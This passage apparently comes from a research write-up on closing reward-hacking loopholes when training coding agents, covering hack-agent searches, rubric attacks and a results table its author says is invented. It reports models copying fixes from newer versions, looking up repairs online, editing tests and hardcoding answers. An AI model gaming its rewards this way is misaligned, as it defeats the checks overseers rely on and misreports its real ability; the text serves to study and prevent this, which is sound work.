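Measurements of the planted loopholes cannot detect an agent exploiting a flaw that nobody planted. One precaution is to search the environment for such flaws before training, as Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes for two large models. In early experiments on software-repair tasks, the company's models had installed newer versions of a program to copy the fix, or looked up the original repair online. Engineers removed leftover build files and later version history, and blocked network access.

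A dedicated hack agent then attacked the prepared environments. Its instructions included example exploits from the early experiments, and it tried those while looking for new ones. It found many that had not appeared in training and that the engineers' clean-up had missed. The engineers fixed these and reran the agent, which repeatedly found more. They stopped when it could no longer find a working exploit in any environment.

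A single round of searching would not have been enough. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) reports a similar process for rubrics, the lists of criteria that judge models use to score answers. One model attacked each rubric, and the system then patched the rubric. After the patch, the attacker found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases.

Even a search that finds no loopholes shows only that this searcher found none. Xiaomi expected the policy to discover shortcuts that the hack agent had missed, so the company kept auditing outputs during training. For most coding tasks, a grader also cancelled the reward for any hack it could confirm. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of outputs throughout, but this figure excludes any the grader failed to recognise.

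Some evidence suggests that such a search can miss simple flaws. Zarov and colleagues used 2,698 MiMo coding tasks in their own training and found that 519 still contained the solution on the project's main branch. The tasks appear to be the roughly 3,000 coding tasks that Xiaomi released with its models. If the released tasks went through the same search, the hack agent missed the leaked solution in almost a fifth of them.

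Zarov and colleagues first found many of their own loopholes by looking at training outputs rather than by reviewing code. They reconstructed the work submitted in each environment's three best sessions and examined what it did. In a closure experiment, researchers can target this effort better by starting with outputs that earned reward but failed the gold check.

### Results that would support the claim

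The table compares three policies after the hardcoding loophole has closed and test editing has stayed open for 300 steps. Test editing doesn't spread in any of them. The figures are invented. With every loophole closed, the same model learns to solve 55% of the problems. Before any training, it exploits the held-out loophole in 1% of attempts, and in 60% when asked to.

| Measurement | Learned the task | Could not move | Moved to an unplanted loophole |
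|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-check accuracy, at closure and at the end | 5%, then 52% | 5%, then 6% | 5%, then 6% |
| Outputs earning reward at the end | 53% | 6% | 90% |
| Test editing, at closure and at the end | 2%, then 0.2% | 0.01%, then 0% | 2%, then 0.1% |
| Extra loophole found in the positive control | Yes | No | Yes |
| Held-out loophole exploited without prompting | 1% | 1% | 30% |
| Held-out loophole exploited when asked | 60% | 60% | 60% |

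Only the first policy supports the claim that the agent learned the intended task. Its accuracy rose almost to the level it could reach without loopholes, and nearly all its rewarded outputs passed the gold check. Test editing was common enough at the closure that it could have spread before the run ended, but it declined. The agent also didn't exploit a new kind of loophole, although it could when asked.

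The decline in test editing would not show that the agent learned the intended task without the result from the held-out loophole. When an exploit that the agent could find fails to spread during training, the most likely reason is that honest solutions earned reward more often and displaced it. The held-out test removes this competition because the model is no longer training. The test should include problems that the agent often fails to solve, since an agent that can easily do the task has little need for an exploit.

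High accuracy can't replace this test. Beigi and colleagues trained a policy that learned to solve about half the problems under complete tests, but it soon went back to hacking when the flawed tests returned.
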